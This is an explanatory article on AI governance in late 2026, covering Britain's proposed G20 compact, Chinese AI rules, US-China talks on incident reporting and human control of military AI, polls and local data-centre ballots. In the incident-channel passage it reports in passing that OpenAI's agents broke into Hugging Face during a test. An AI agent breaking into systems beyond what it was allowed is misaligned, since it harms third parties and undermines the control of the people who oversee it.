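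On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be developed with little or no human work. He will use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the group's summit in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check developers' work, and AI is used for good purposes and kept from people who would misuse it.

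Burnham relied partly on advice from the institute, which wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute's staff believe, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them. They have tested many frontier models and don't sell any, so their view deserves more weight than a company's. But their employer gains influence if other countries come to Britain for testing.

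None of the four aims would limit capabilities or speed, and Burnham has not proposed a penalty for breaking them. The aims are closer to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted than to a pause. The G20 normally decides by consensus, so Trump could block the compact. Even if he doesn't, AI may be far more capable by the summit.

Burnham has more control over spending. The latest budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. He has also promised to pass a bill that would bring data centres under cybersecurity rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The need is fairly clear, because an attack in late November disrupted the government department that pays benefits. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not yet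 identified who the attackers were.

### What does China want?

China's government controls public AI services more closely than any Western government does. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow rules on political content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material. These rules mainly protect the government's control over what people read, and do much less to stop a laboratory from training a model that could escape human control.

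The Chinese government also cares about growth. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi Jinping called AI an engine of growth and urged other countries to adopt it more widely. Open models help with this, because foreign companies that build on Chinese models do not depend on American ones. But open weights would be hard to reconcile with strict control over content, since people abroad can remove the restrictions.

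Chinese officials reacted angrily to Amodei's first pacing essay, in which he said a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei had asked for both cooperation on safety and tighter chip restrictions in the essay, and Beijing unsurprisingly paid more attention to the request for restrictions.

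The officials had not rejected talks. Two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China might take it for a deliberate attack. An American official could explain the break-in, provided the company had noticed it and told the government. The two sides also need to agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model or a market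 crash would count, and who would answer the call at each end.

In Shenzhen in November, the two leaders went a little further and agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. But "involved" is a weak requirement in the new agreement. An officer who approved 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day would meet it while spending less than 30 seconds on each. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency described Xi's words more generally, as a call to work together to keep AI under human control.

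Neither agreement limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent also said American laboratories must keep their lead, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks anything like an arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The talks could still make a later slowdown easier. American officials said they expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and governments that use similar tests would agree on a limit more easily.

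### What do voters want?

Most Americans favour caution when pollsters ask about it directly. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center survey in August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far.

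Both surveys were done before the incidents of 2026, which probably haven't made people less worried about AI. But respondents didn't have to choose between safety rules and staying ahead of China, which is how Trump presents the issue. People also rarely base their vote on an issue just because they have an opinion about it.

Data centres seem to have affected votes more. On 3 November 2026, voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand residents, where voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects. Other trackers counted as many as 46 measures, with similarly lopsided results.

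The limits vary widely. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, more than three-quarters of voters chose outright bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Other places adopted 180-day pauses or capped a site's electricity use, typically at 25 megawatts. That would run about 18,000 Nvidia H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Twenty-five megawatts is enough for many ordinary services but is only about 6% of the capacity of the site Anthropic uses in Indiana. The New Republic's *States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) has a misleading title, because all of these votes were local.

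The results don't show that voters support pacing AI development. Jamil Davis, who canvassed voters in northern Florida, told Capital B that people talked about data centres and utility bills (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). Someone can oppose a noisy data centre next door and still want better AI as soon as possible. Residents started more than half of the measures, so the places that voted were probably more hostile to data centres than average. A national survey by the news site Heatmap in August, which avoids that bias, still found that 75% opposed data centres in their own communities.

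Local limits have also done little so far to slow AI. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. The industry expects to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. A company that one town turns away can build in another, unless enough towns, or a whole state, refuse. Texas may become such a state, because its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres.

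Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the same elections. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat a Republican senator whom he had called "the face of data centers", by 50% to 45.1%. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so the figure includes people who cared only about electricity bills. It could also include people who voted for a candidate because they liked AI. Keith Durkin, whose university had polled Ohioans about data centres, warned against assuming that the issue directly caused the results, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

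The new Congress meets in January, and Democrats have not yet agreed how to organise their work on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special Senate committee, while Chris Van Hollen prefers a joint panel of both houses (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Trump can veto whatever they pass. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. They could instead attach safety rules to a bill he wants, or offer him limits on state laws in exchange for his signature. The FRONTIER Act would limit state laws much less than he has asked for, because it would set a minimum standard and let California and New York keep their stricter rules.
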